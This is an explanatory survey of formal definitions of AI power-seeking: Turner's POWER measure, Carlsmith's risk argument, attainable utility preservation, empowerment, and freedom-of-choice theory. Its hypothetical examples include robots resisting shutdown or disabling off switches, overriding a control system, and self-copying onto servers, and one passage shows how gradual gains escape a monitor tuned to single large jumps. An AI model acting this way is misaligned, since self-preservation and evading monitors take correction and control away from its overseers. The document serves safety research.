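# Defining AI power-seeking by what an agent could achieve from each state

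## Power as the ability to achieve many goals

In AI safety, power-seeking is behaviour by which an AI system gains or keeps the means to achieve its objectives, such as money, computing resources or its own continued operation. Researchers worry that a capable system could take those means away from people, and that a very wide range of objectives would give it some reason to do so. Because "power" is a vague word, several researchers since 2019 have tried to define it exactly. They score each situation by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. An action counts as power-seeking if it leads to situations with higher scores.

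Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and use money and physical restraint as examples. Someone with savings can more easily travel, study, see a good doctor, start a business or support a cause, and having money makes very few goals harder to reach. Someone locked in a room is cut off from nearly everything they might want to do, unless they meant to stay there anyway.

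Turner and colleagues take this definition from the philosopher Faridun Sattarov's book on power and technology. On what they call the dispositional view, an agent has power even when not using it, just as sugar is soluble while still in the packet. *Power and Technology*, an unfavourable review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes Sattarov's contrast between "power over", which is episodic, and "power to", which is dispositional. Literacy is dispositional because people who can read keep that ability while they are asleep. Sattarov is a pluralist who thinks that different analyses of power describe different aspects of one complicated thing. Turner and colleagues likewise present the dispositional view as one prominent answer among many.

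An agent can therefore have a great deal of power and never use it. Vetter points out in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* that we can only refrain from an action if we have the ability to perform it. A miser with a fortune is powerful in this sense, but watching how the miser lives would give a poor estimate of that power. Measuring power means working out what the agent could do, which depends on its situation as well as its skills. A person behind a locked door has the same skills as before but can achieve less with them.

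### States, rewards and optimal value

To work out what an agent could do, Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of making decisions step by step. The model has a set of states, each describing everything the model represents about the agent's situation. In every state the agent picks an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action, not on earlier ones.

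The setup so far doesn't include the agent's goal. A reward function represents a goal by assigning each state a number for how desirable it is under that goal. Turner and colleagues begin with a "rewardless" process, which has only states, actions and transitions, so that they can hold the environment fixed and try different reward functions in it.

A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each state. To compare policies one adds up the rewards along the way, with later rewards counting for less. The discount rate, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 by which reward is multiplied for each step of delay, so a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and onwards is worth

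R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, from very little beyond the next step when γ is near 0 to almost as much as immediate rewards when γ is near 1. For a given reward function, the optimal value of a state is the largest discounted total reward that any policy can obtain starting from that state, or the largest average total if outcomes are partly random.

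The environment in Turner and colleagues' case study is small enough to compute one by hand. This report names its states after rooms. From the starting state, the agent can switch itself off, which puts it in a terminal state that it can never leave. It can also go left, into a group of rooms that this example doesn't use, or right, into a hall. The hall leads to a study and a library, and the agent can stay in either or walk between them. Suppose the study has a reward of 1, every other state has a reward of 0, and γ is 1/2.

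The values are easiest to find by working backwards from the study. An agent that stays there collects 1 now and is in the same position one step later, but rewards from then on count half as much. The value V of being in the study is therefore V = 1 + V/2, so V = 2. The hall has no reward of its own and is one step from the study, so its value is half of 2, or 1. The start is one step further back, so its value is 1/2. Adding the rewards directly gives the same answer, because the agent reaches the study after two steps and collects 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/2.

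The optimal value is 1/2 only if no other policy does better. Walking back and forth between the study and the library collects a reward only on every other step, for a total of 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. Going left or switching off collects nothing. The values change a good deal if the agent is more patient, meaning γ is higher. At γ = 0.9 the study is worth 10 and the start 8.1, so an agent at the start has 81% of the value it would have in the study, compared with 25% at γ = 1/2.

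Now move the reward of 1 from the study to the off state, and put γ back to 1/2.

| State | Optimal value, reward in the study | Optimal value, reward in the off state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 1 |
| Study | 2 | 0 |
| Library | 1 | 0 |
| Off | 0 | 2 |

For an agent with this second goal, being off is the best outcome, and the study is worthless. Optimal value for one reward function therefore measures only how well a state suits one goal. To measure power, Turner and colleagues average optimal value over a distribution of reward functions. Their measure, POWER, is a rescaled version of that average.

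The set-up makes substantial assumptions by representing a goal as a discounted sum of rewards attached to states. Many goals don't obviously fit this form. For example, keeping a promise depends on what happened earlier, which the states may not record. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, counts this among the limits of such results. He instead uses finite decision trees, in which the agent can rank the final outcomes in any order.

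Optimal value also assumes that the agent always chooses the best action. A beginner and a grandmaster given the same winning chess position would get the same score, even if the beginner couldn't find the winning moves. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues relax the assumption of optimality, but they leave it to future work to extend the theory to the policies that real systems learn.

### Why researchers want a definition

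Much of the interest comes from one argument about existential risk, meaning the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets it out in six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would bring them.
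2. There are strong incentives to build such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power over humans, with high impact (he suggests more than a trillion dollars of damage).
5. This grows until roughly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
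6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

He put the chance of all six at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

The argument depends on power-seeking from its third premise onward, so the definition of the term matters. Carlsmith defines misaligned power-seeking as "active efforts by an AI system to gain and maintain power" that its designers did not intend and that arise from problems with its objectives. He contrasts this with a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. People may die as a result, but the system isn't hacking into extra computers to plan its deliveries, and it doesn't resist when engineers take it off the grid. Carlsmith thinks such failures are far less dangerous than power-seeking, because the power the system already has limits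 the harm, and people who notice the problem can correct it.

He defines power only loosely, as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment, and refers readers to Turner's work for a more formal definition. He also suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name, since an agent with more options is more likely to find one it prefers.

The usual reason for expecting machines to seek power without being told to is the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom (2012) formulated in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to this thesis, some things are useful for achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Even an agent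 that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check repeatedly that it has made 32.

Bostrom qualified this thesis in several ways that summaries tend to omit. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that cannot easily acquire resources or that competes with others of similar strength. The thesis also does not specify which actions an agent will take to get what it needs.

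Power plays little explicit part in that paper. Tarsney observes that later researchers grouped most of the items on the list under power, which is easy to do because a dead agent can't pursue its goals, and resources and information help it to. He adds that even if convergence is granted, the risk argument still requires both that it is hard to be confident, before deployment, that training has removed the tendency, and that a superhuman agent that valued power would be catastrophic for people.

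Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to an earlier step in the argument. He divides Bostrom's thesis into two claims, "goal realization" (certain things would help with a wide range of goals) and "goal pursuit" (a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things). Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that the risk argument depends on a stronger claim than either, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

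This seems right but incomplete. A power score averages optimal values across many goals, so it measures how useful a position would be for achieving them. Using the score to predict what a particular agent will do requires further assumptions about that agent's goals and how it chooses.

### Outcome, causal and motivational definitions

Carlsmith defines power-seeking in terms of "active efforts", while Turner and colleagues define it in terms of reaching higher-scoring states. These are different kinds of definition. An outcome definition classes behaviour as power-seeking if it leads to a more powerful position. A causal definition also requires that the gain in power help explain why the behaviour occurs, for instance because training reinforced the behaviour for increasing the agent's power. A motivational definition requires that gaining power be part of the agent's own reason for acting,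 whether as an end or as a means to something else.

An experiment that Carlsmith describes shows that AI agents can learn to control objects without being directly rewarded for it. OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. Neither team earned reward for touching the objects, but the hiders learned to take a ramp before the seekers could reach it and lock it inside their own room.

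Suppose holding the ramp lets the hiders achieve more than they otherwise could. Taking it is then power-seeking on an outcome definition. It also qualifies on a causal definition, because controlling the ramp won games and training therefore reinforced it. Whether it qualifies on a motivational definition depends on what was going on inside the agents, and Carlsmith says it isn't clear how much planning to ascribe to them. If an untrained hider locked the ramp in the room by chance, it would end up in the same position, so the outcome definition would still apply, but the other two would not. A hider that planned to take the ramp and failed would have the motive but would not meet the outcome definition.

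Recent usage often leaves out the motive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes power-seeking as a tendency to preserve options and acquire resources that help with whatever goals a system has. Its example is a system that manages a company's supply chain, which can behave this way without "wanting" power in any human sense, because this is an effective way to run a supply chain. That description would fit either an outcome definition or a causal one. Bostrom had a related worry about the word "drives", which the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had used for the same tendencies. He pointed out that we wouldn't normally say people have a drive to file a tax return, even though filing one is useful to people with all sorts of goals.

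A large practical advantage of the outcome definition is that it can be computed. Given a model of the environment, a researcher lists the states and transitions, chooses the reward functions to average over, solves for the optimal values and compares the positions that different actions lead to. A designer could do this before the agent is built. The calculation does not require finding out what the agent wants, which is useful because advanced systems are hard to interpret and, as Thorstad acknowledges in setting out the case he criticises, a system with bad goals may have reason to hide them. It also somewhat weakens the complaint that talk of power-seeking machines projects human instincts onto software, since it does not assume that the agent has any.

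## When an action counts as power-seeking

Turner and colleagues treat power-seeking as a comparison between two actions. In a given state and at a given discount rate, action a seeks more POWER than action b if

expected POWER of the state after a ≥ expected POWER of the state after b

"Expected" means averaged over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The inequality allows ties, so "more" means "at least as much", and two actions that lead to states with equal POWER each count as seeking more POWER than the other.

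Applying the definition takes the exact formula for POWER:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [optimal value of s − R(s)]

The definition subtracts R(s), the reward of the present state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front turns a discounted total into something like an average reward per step. Without it, the scores of patient agents would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

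Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In the earlier example with the rooms, an agent in the off state collects the same reward forever, and that reward averages 1/2, so the off state has a POWER of 1/2. An agent in the hall can walk to the study or the library, whichever has the higher reward, and stay there. The larger of two such rewards averages 2/3, so the hall has a POWER of 2/3. At the start, going right therefore seeks more POWER than switching off. With n final states to choose from, the POWER is n/(n + 1).

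### Compared with what?

Under this definition, the claim "this agent sought power" is incomplete unless it specifies the alternative action. The same action can count as power-seeking relative to one alternative but not another.

A warehouse robot is next to a gate that is about to close. If it waits, the gate closes and the robot can enter either of two bays. If it props the gate open, it can enter those two bays or a third. It can also switch itself off. Whichever bay it enters, it stays there for good, and the model records only which bay that is. Rewards are random as before, and γ is very close to 1. Before it acts, the robot could end up in any of the three bays or off, so its present state has a POWER of about 4/5.

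| Action | POWER afterwards | Change from doing nothing | Change from the previous state | Change from the least powerful option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prop the gate open | 3/4 | +1/12 | −1/20 | +1/4 |
| Wait | 2/3 | 0 | −2/15 | +1/6 |
| Switch off | 1/2 | −1/6 | −3/10 | 0 |

Only propping the gate open gains POWER compared with doing nothing. Waiting also gains POWER if the baseline is the least powerful option, but that baseline would make nearly everything a robot with an off switch does power-seeking. No action gains POWER compared with the previous state.

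That last result doesn't depend on the details of the warehouse. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's doctoral dissertation (2022), proves that no action can raise the expected POWER of a perfectly patient agent (γ = 1, where POWER is the limit of the formula as γ approaches 1) above its present level, because the POWER of the present state already accounts for everything the agent could reach from it. For such an agent, power-seeking consists of keeping POWER from falling rather than raising it.

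Doing nothing is the most natural of these baselines, and it works sensibly for shutdown. If an operator is about to turn the robot off, waiting leads to a POWER of 1/2, and blocking the operator counts as a gain. But with this baseline, whether an action is power-seeking depends on what the rest of the world does while the agent is idle, so the same action can count as power-seeking on one day and not on another.

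### Gambles and spending

The definition averages POWER over an action's possible outcomes, before anyone knows which will occur. Suppose the robot can also try to override the warehouse's control system. With probability 0.6 it succeeds and can choose among nine bays, for a POWER of 9/10. Otherwise a guard turns it off, for a POWER of 1/2. The expected POWER is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, which is more than the 2/3 from waiting. The attempt therefore seeks more POWER than waiting does, even when it fails and leaves the robot worse off. If the chance of success were only 0.1, the expected POWER would be 0.54, and the attempt would not count even if it succeeded.

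This refines the earlier conclusion about the hide-and-seek agents. A hider that tries to take the ramp and fails doesn't count as seeking power under a definition based on where it actually ends up. Under Turner and colleagues' version, the attempt can still count if the odds of success were good enough. Someone investigating a failed attempt would therefore have to estimate those odds.

An agent's POWER usually falls when the agent uses it. Once the robot enters the bay it wants, it can't leave, and its POWER drops from 3/4 to 1/2, the same as if it were off. Turner compares this to a consumer who earns money to spend it. A policy can likewise choose the most power-seeking action available in one state and the least power-seeking one in the next. He concludes that it makes little sense to sort policies into those that seek POWER and those that don't.

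POWER measures what an agent could still do, so a falling score is a poor guide to how large an effect the agent has just had. An agent that put all its money and computers into one irreversible project would finish with little POWER, even if the project changed the lives of millions of people.

### Reversible steps and gradual gains

Most of an agent's actions are easy to undo, and such actions change POWER very little. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

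Neighboring states have similar POWER because an agent in the worse one can step into the better one and then do whatever it would have done there. The agent loses only one step, which accounts for at most a share 1 − γ of the rescaled total. For example, a robot in a cupboard next to a busy corridor has nearly as much POWER as a robot in the corridor, as long as the cupboard stays unlocked.

We need only half of this argument to limit gains. If the agent can move with certainty from its present state to one with more POWER in a single step, its POWER rises by at most 1 − γ, whether or not it can go back. Limiting losses does require a way back, because an agent that walks through a door that locks behind it can lose a great deal of POWER in one step.

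An agent could also gain power gradually. By the same reasoning, its total gain over k steps is at most 1 − γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, fifty steps could raise POWER by up to about 0.39, with no single step adding more than 0.01. A monitor that raised an alarm only when a single step added more than 0.05 would miss this, but comparing the agent's current POWER with its POWER fifty steps earlier would reveal the gain.

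For a more patient agent, even that comparison shows little. At γ = 0.999, POWER can rise by at most about 0.05 over fifty steps. If an AI system can copy itself onto fifty servers, one per minute, with nothing to stop it, and is patient enough, it has nearly as much POWER before the first copy as after the last. This is correct on the dispositional view of power, since the system could have made the copies all along, but it is much less useful to an engineer who wants to know when the copying started.

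But if engineers will close the security hole in the next minute, copying now and doing nothing lead to very different positions, so the difference in POWER can be large. The definition is therefore good at detecting actions that keep an option from closing, but bad at detecting the slow use of an option that would have stayed open anyway.

### When the best action gives up POWER

The best action doesn't always seek POWER, even though POWER is defined using optimal values. Turner and colleagues give a small example in which the agent can go north, to a state with a POWER of 3/4, or north-east, to a state with a POWER of 2/3. Going north seeks more POWER, but with independent, uniformly random rewards, north is optimal with probability 1/3 and north-east with probability 2/3.

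The two scores are what one would expect from a choice among three final outcomes and a choice among two. From the northern state, the agent can reach every state worth staying in that it can reach from the north-east state, plus one more. The northern state therefore has a long-run advantage only for the third of reward functions that give the highest reward to this extra outcome. Because POWER is an average over reward functions, that third raises the northern state's score, even though going north is a detour for the rest.

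In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner gave a more everyday version, in which you can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot, and could spend a little time upgrading your teleporter to reach that spot too. The upgrade increases your power, but for nearly every destination, the best plan is to skip it and go directly.

The gap can be wider when the agent is impatient. In one environment Turner describes, going right always leads to the more powerful state. With a discount factor of γ = 0.12 and rewards skewed towards the high end, going the other way is optimal with a probability of about 0.91.

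A critic raised a related problem in an online discussion of the paper, using an example of five states in a row. In each of the first four, the agent can stay where it is or move to the next. The last state, which stands for shutdown, has no exit. The following figures assume uniformly random rewards and an agent with γ very close to 1.

| Present state | POWER if it stays | POWER if it moves on | Share of reward functions that favour moving on |
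|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Staying put always seeks more POWER than moving on, because the agent can still move on later but can't come back once it has. But in the first three states most reward functions favour moving on, since the highest reward probably lies further down the street. The critic said he didn't object to exceptions as such, but wanted a reasonably simple account of which environments the paper's main claim covers and why those environments matter.

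Turner replied that the example supports his view about where agents end up. Only one reward function in five ranks the last state highest, so most optimal agents stop somewhere before it and avoid shutdown. He added that his result about individual choices doesn't apply to the example, because it requires that the long-run outcomes available after one action not overlap with those available after the other. On the one-way street they do overlap. He agreed that the example shows the optimal action can differ from the power-seeking one, and that the paper should have explained this better.

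Turner and the critic both seem to be right, but about different questions. Turner's reply holds for the agent's destination, and shutdown does affect which destinations remain because an agent that has been shut down can't do anything else. The critic's point holds for anyone who scores actions one at a time, since a car on this street would lose POWER at every step until it reached its chosen parking space. The theorems about what most reward functions favour come with conditions like this one, which a later section covers.

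### Attainable utility preservation

A designer who wants to discourage power-seeking has to pick a baseline and write it into the agent's objective. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a way to do this called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The paper started from the problem that designers often get reward functions wrong. A badly specified reward might lead a factory robot to break expensive equipment, and correcting the reward afterwards wouldn't repair it. AUP therefore gives the agent its task and also penalises it for changing its ability to do other things.

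The designer adds a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each of them, Qᵢ(s, a) is the largest discounted total that the agent could obtain after taking action a in state s. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the task. The denominator stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

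The penalty uses the absolute value of each difference, so it covers gains as well as losses in what the agent can attain. Turner explains why with the example of an agent that is about to be shut off. Avoiding shutdown raises what the agent can attain for nearly every auxiliary goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it from hiding from its operators.

The AUP penalty is also stricter than a penalty on changes in average optimal value. If an action improves the agent's prospects for one goal by 3 and worsens them for another by 3, the average doesn't change, but the AUP differences add up to 6. Where doing nothing means staying in place, an agent can't escape the penalty by dividing a large change into small ones, because the differences along the way add up to at least the difference between the beginning and the end. AUP therefore handles gradual change better than a monitor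 that checks for one large jump.

The dissertation compares three definitions of "doing nothing". A starting-state baseline compares the agent's prospects with those it had at the beginning. This counts changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands, against the agent. An inaction baseline compares the agent's prospects with those it would have if it had never acted. This can reward strange behaviour. A robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may put it back on the belt afterwards, because the vase would have broken if the robot had not acted. A stepwise baseline compares acting now with doing nothing now, starting from the agent's current state.

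Delayed effects can also make the penalty too small. Suppose an agent will be turned off unless it disables a switch within two steps, and an auxiliary goal gives 1 for every step that it stays on. At γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 and doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable it at the next step. The difference is only 1, even though the action eventually decides whether the agent can be stopped. The same effect hides the gradual copying in the earlier example. Turner's remedy is to compare acting once and then doing nothing for several steps with doing nothing throughout. The agent is then on in one case and off in the other, so the penalty is large.

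He tested these choices in five small grid worlds. In each, the agent could cause a different side effect: pushing a crate into a corner permanently, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back where it would break, or stopping a pallet from reaching a person.

| Version of the agent | Tests it failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off switch |
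| Starting-state baseline | Off switch, pallet |
| Inaction baseline | Vase |
| Stepwise baseline, losses only | Off switch |
| Stepwise baseline, one step ahead | Off switch |
| Stepwise baseline, several steps ahead | None |

The failures occur where the reasoning about baselines predicts, which supports that reasoning more than it supports the method's safety in larger settings. Each test isolates one kind of fault in a very small world. Four of the tests come from earlier papers, and Turner and his co-authors added the off-switch test. More surprisingly, five random auxiliary goals were enough. When λ was above 1, the agent was too cautious and never completed a task that ended the episode, because ending it would have left the agent unable to achieve any auxiliary goal.

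The stepwise baseline has its own fault, which Turner discussed on AXRP. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, credited the following example to the researcher Victoria Krakovna. A robot opens the front door to leave a house, and the wind will break a vase inside unless the robot closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, doing nothing means that the vase breaks. Closing the door changes what the robot can attain compared with doing nothing, so the method penalizes the robot for preventing damage that it would otherwise have caused. Looking several steps ahead makes this worse, because the method then penalizes the robot once for opening the door and again for closing it. Turner said he did not know of a clean solution.

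Some environments don't let the agent do nothing. Turner's example is a branching path on which the agent must always move forward, closing off some options as it goes. He suggested that a good default preserves the agent's power to pursue whatever goal its designers might later give it. That seems sensible, but it makes the choice of baseline depend on power, which the baseline was supposed to help measure.

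*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the comparison to language-model agents, replacing optimal values with scores from a group of overseers. Turner had already become less hopeful about using AUP to restrain very capable systems. He argued that even if developers could reliably control how much impact a system may have, competing companies would each have a reason to allow a little more.

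## Other ways to measure how much an agent could do

Calculating POWER requires choosing which reward functions to average over. Several other measures avoid some or all of that choice. They score a state by what the agent could bring about from it, whether or not that would serve any particular goal.

### Empowerment

The best-known of these measures is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005. They wanted a single measure that would apply equally to money in a bank account, a chimpanzee's social status and the sugar around a bacterium. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea by asking whether you would rather own a corkscrew. Most people would, even if they have no bottle to open. Being rich, healthy and free has a similar appeal, because it prepares a person for many situations.

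To define empowerment, let A be a sequence of n actions and S what the agent observes afterwards. The mutual information between them is

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the observation, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the agent's actions are known. If the actions strongly affect the observation, knowing them removes a lot of uncertainty, and the mutual information is high. The mutual information also depends on how the agent picks its actions, and it is zero if the agent always does the same thing. Empowerment is therefore the largest mutual information that any way of randomly choosing the n actions could produce from the agent's present state.

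The random choice is used only in the calculation, and the agent doesn't have to behave that way. Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment measures how an agent could affect the world, so an agent can have a lot of it while sitting still. POWER is dispositional in the same way. But empowerment also depends on what the agent can perceive. An agent that can move between two rooms but can't tell them apart has no empowerment.

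Suppose a robot heads for one of two rooms and gets there 90% of the time, but otherwise ends up in the other. Its empowerment is 0.53 bits. This would fall to zero if the robot reached the room it chose only half the time, and rise to one bit if it always did. When each action has only one possible result, H(S | A) is zero, and H(S) is largest when all the reachable observations are equally likely. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can reach. In a maze, for instance, it is the logarithm of the number of squares the agent could be on after n steps.

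The environment with the study and the library shows how this differs from POWER. Its left side includes a kitchen and a pantry. The agent can stay in the kitchen, but from the pantry it must return to the kitchen at the next step. For a very patient agent with independent, uniformly random rewards, the study has a POWER of 2/3 and the kitchen has 7/12, because an agent that prefers the pantry can spend only every other step there.

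Empowerment is the same in the study and the kitchen. After any number of steps, an agent that starts in the study can be in the study or the library, and one that starts in the kitchen can be in the kitchen or the pantry, since it can wait in the kitchen and cross on the last step. Both rooms therefore have one bit of empowerment at every horizon, and the off state has zero.

Turner and colleagues make two further objections. One is that someone has to choose the horizon n, and the agent's discount rate doesn't determine it. For example, an agent might start in a lobby with two side rooms, each of which it must leave at once. Its empowerment in the lobby is one bit when n is odd, because it can end up in either side room, and zero when n is even, because it must be back in the lobby. Empowerment therefore never converges as n grows, but the lobby's POWER approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

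The other objection is that measuring only where the agent ends up ignores what happens on the way. Turner and colleagues describe two environments with equal empowerment at every horizon. In both, the agent passes through an intermediate state before reaching a later one, but it can choose the two states independently in only one of the environments. Similarly, a traveller who can combine any lunch stop with any hotel controls more of the trip than one who must pick between two package tours, even if both travellers can end the day at the same hotels.

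Turner and colleagues accept that researchers could fix empowerment, perhaps by looking at the whole path of states that each fixed policy produces. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) credits Tiomkin and colleagues with a version of empowerment that covers sequences of states. The last column below applies Turner and colleagues' suggestion to the rooms, for two or more steps.

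| Present state | POWER, γ near 1 | Empowerment, final position | Empowerment, whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Kitchen | 7/12 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Study | 2/3 | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |

The repair puts the study ahead of the kitchen because it counts one more path from the study. A fixed policy can produce two paths from the kitchen (staying there or alternating with the pantry) and three from the study (staying there, moving to the library and staying there, or alternating between the two). But no reward function makes alternating between the study and the library better than both of the study's other paths, and without that path the kitchen and the study tie again at one bit. POWER ranks the study higher because staying in the library is better than visiting the pantry every other step, and counting paths doesn't measure that difference.

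### Influence that serves no goal

Counting paths also gives an agent credit for influence that nobody would want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows this with a robot that assists a person who has one of four goals. The paper uses a path-based version of empowerment, which already includes the repair. The robot can let the person operate a board of seven switches or reach the goals, but not both.

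With the board, the person has eight options at each of three steps, flipping one switch or none. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible paths, or 9 bits. With the goals available, the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none, which makes 13 paths, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the board, leaving the person unable to achieve any of the four goals.

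POWER avoids this mistake only if the reward functions are suitable. If every setting of the seven switches had its own independent random reward, a very patient person would have a POWER of 128/129 with the board and 5/6 with the goals, so POWER would also be higher with the board. POWER's advantage here is that a designer can make the switches irrelevant by averaging only over reward functions that ignore them. Empowerment has no reward functions, so the designer would have to leave the switches out of what the agent observes.

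Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared measures in 1,000 random environments without irrelevant switches. Each had 50 states, and in every state the person chose among eight actions that led, with different probabilities, to five outcomes. One of their scores depends on the person's best chance of bringing about each outcome. In this simple setting, it ranks states in the same order as average optimal value would if each reward function rewarded a single outcome. The average rank correlation between this score and empowerment was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. So even in conditions that favoured agreement, empowerment and an average over goals often ranked two states in opposite orders.

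### Ranking sets of options

Economists have long debated a simpler version of this problem, in which a person picks one option from a set. In a 1979 paper on "preference for flexibility", David Kreps considered people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. Someone who doesn't yet know whether she will want fish or meat has a reason to prefer a restaurant that serves both. Kreps assumed that adding items never makes a menu worse. He also assumed that if adding some items to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a larger version of that menu doesn't either. He proved that anyone whose ranking of menus meets these conditions chooses as if she had a list of possible future tastes, found the value of the menu's best item under each taste, and added up those values.

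Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, left tastes out. They wanted to rank sets by the freedom they offer, and started from three axioms:

1. Any two sets with only one option offer equal freedom, since neither offers a choice.
2. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

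These axioms allow only one ranking. The first implies that tea alone offers as much freedom as coffee alone. The third lets us add juice to both, so tea and juice offer as much freedom as coffee and juice. Repeating this step shows that all sets of the same size offer equal freedom. The second implies that tea and coffee offer more freedom than tea alone, and adding juice to both shows that three options offer more than two. Freedom therefore depends only on the number of options, a principle that Pattanaik and Xu themselves call naive. Empowerment gives the same ranking in a deterministic world, because there it is the logarithm of the number of options, which rises with that number.

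The main objection to counting options is that near-duplicates add little freedom. Suppose one commuter can take a train or a red bus, and another can take the red bus or a blue bus that runs the same route at the same times. Counting gives both commuters equal freedom. This result follows from the third axiom, which requires the red bus to add as much freedom when the other option is the blue bus as when it is the train. A measure that avoids this result needs information about how similar the options are, or about what people might want from them.

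Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995 to bring preferences back in by averaging over those that a person might come to have:

V(A) = average over possible preferences of [value of the best option in A]

This has the same form as average optimal value, with the policies available from a state in place of the options and reward functions in place of the preferences. POWER extends the idea from a single choice to an agent that acts over many steps.

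Averaging over preferences discounts the second bus only if those preferences treat the two buses as equivalent. Suppose values are random between 0 and 1, and nobody cares about the colour of a bus. The two buses then always have the same value, which averages 1/2, while the better of a train and a bus averages 2/3. If the red and blue buses instead get independent values, the better of the two also averages 2/3, and averaging gives the same ranking as counting. Handling duplicates therefore depends on choosing the right preferences to average over, and the same is true of POWER when states are duplicated.

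Foster (1993), in *Notes on Effective Freedom*, suggests a way to use many possible preferences without averaging them. One set offers more effective freedom than another if, under every preference in a chosen collection, it contains something at least as good as everything in the other set. Suppose some people prefer tea to milk and milk to coffee, while others have the opposite order. All of them do better with a choice of tea and coffee than with milk alone. Foster points out that, depending on the preferences in the collection, this approach can amount to ranking sets by their single best option or by how many options they contain. It doesn't require probabilities for the different preferences, but it can't rank tea alone against coffee alone when people disagree about which is better.

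### Comparing sets of lotteries

Tarsney makes a similar trade for agents that face uncertainty. He compares the sets of lotteries that an agent can bring about from different positions, instead of giving each position a score. A lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes, such as a 70% chance of one outcome and a 30% chance of another. Each strategy the agent could follow produces one lottery, and the agent can also mix strategies at random. With three possible outcomes, every lottery is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty of one outcome. The lotteries an agent can bring about form a region of the triangle, and a more powerful agent has a larger region.

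"Larger" can mean several things, and Tarsney defines four relations between two positions, A and B. For each relation, he asks how an agent with randomly generated goals would choose between A and B. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and that the process generating its goals treats all outcomes alike and excludes no pattern of preferences except total indifference.

| Relation | A offers more power than B if | Choice of an agent with random goals |
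|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | More likely to choose A |
| Interiority | every lottery in B is strictly inside A's region | Almost certain to choose A |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely to choose A |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | More likely to choose A |

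Inclusion applies when an agent keeps all its options and gains new ones, which leaves it no worse off under any goal and better off under some. Tarsney argues that survival usually fits, because a destroyed agent has only the lottery that results from doing nothing, and a surviving agent could choose that too. Free information fits a version of inclusion that allows ties, since an agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway.

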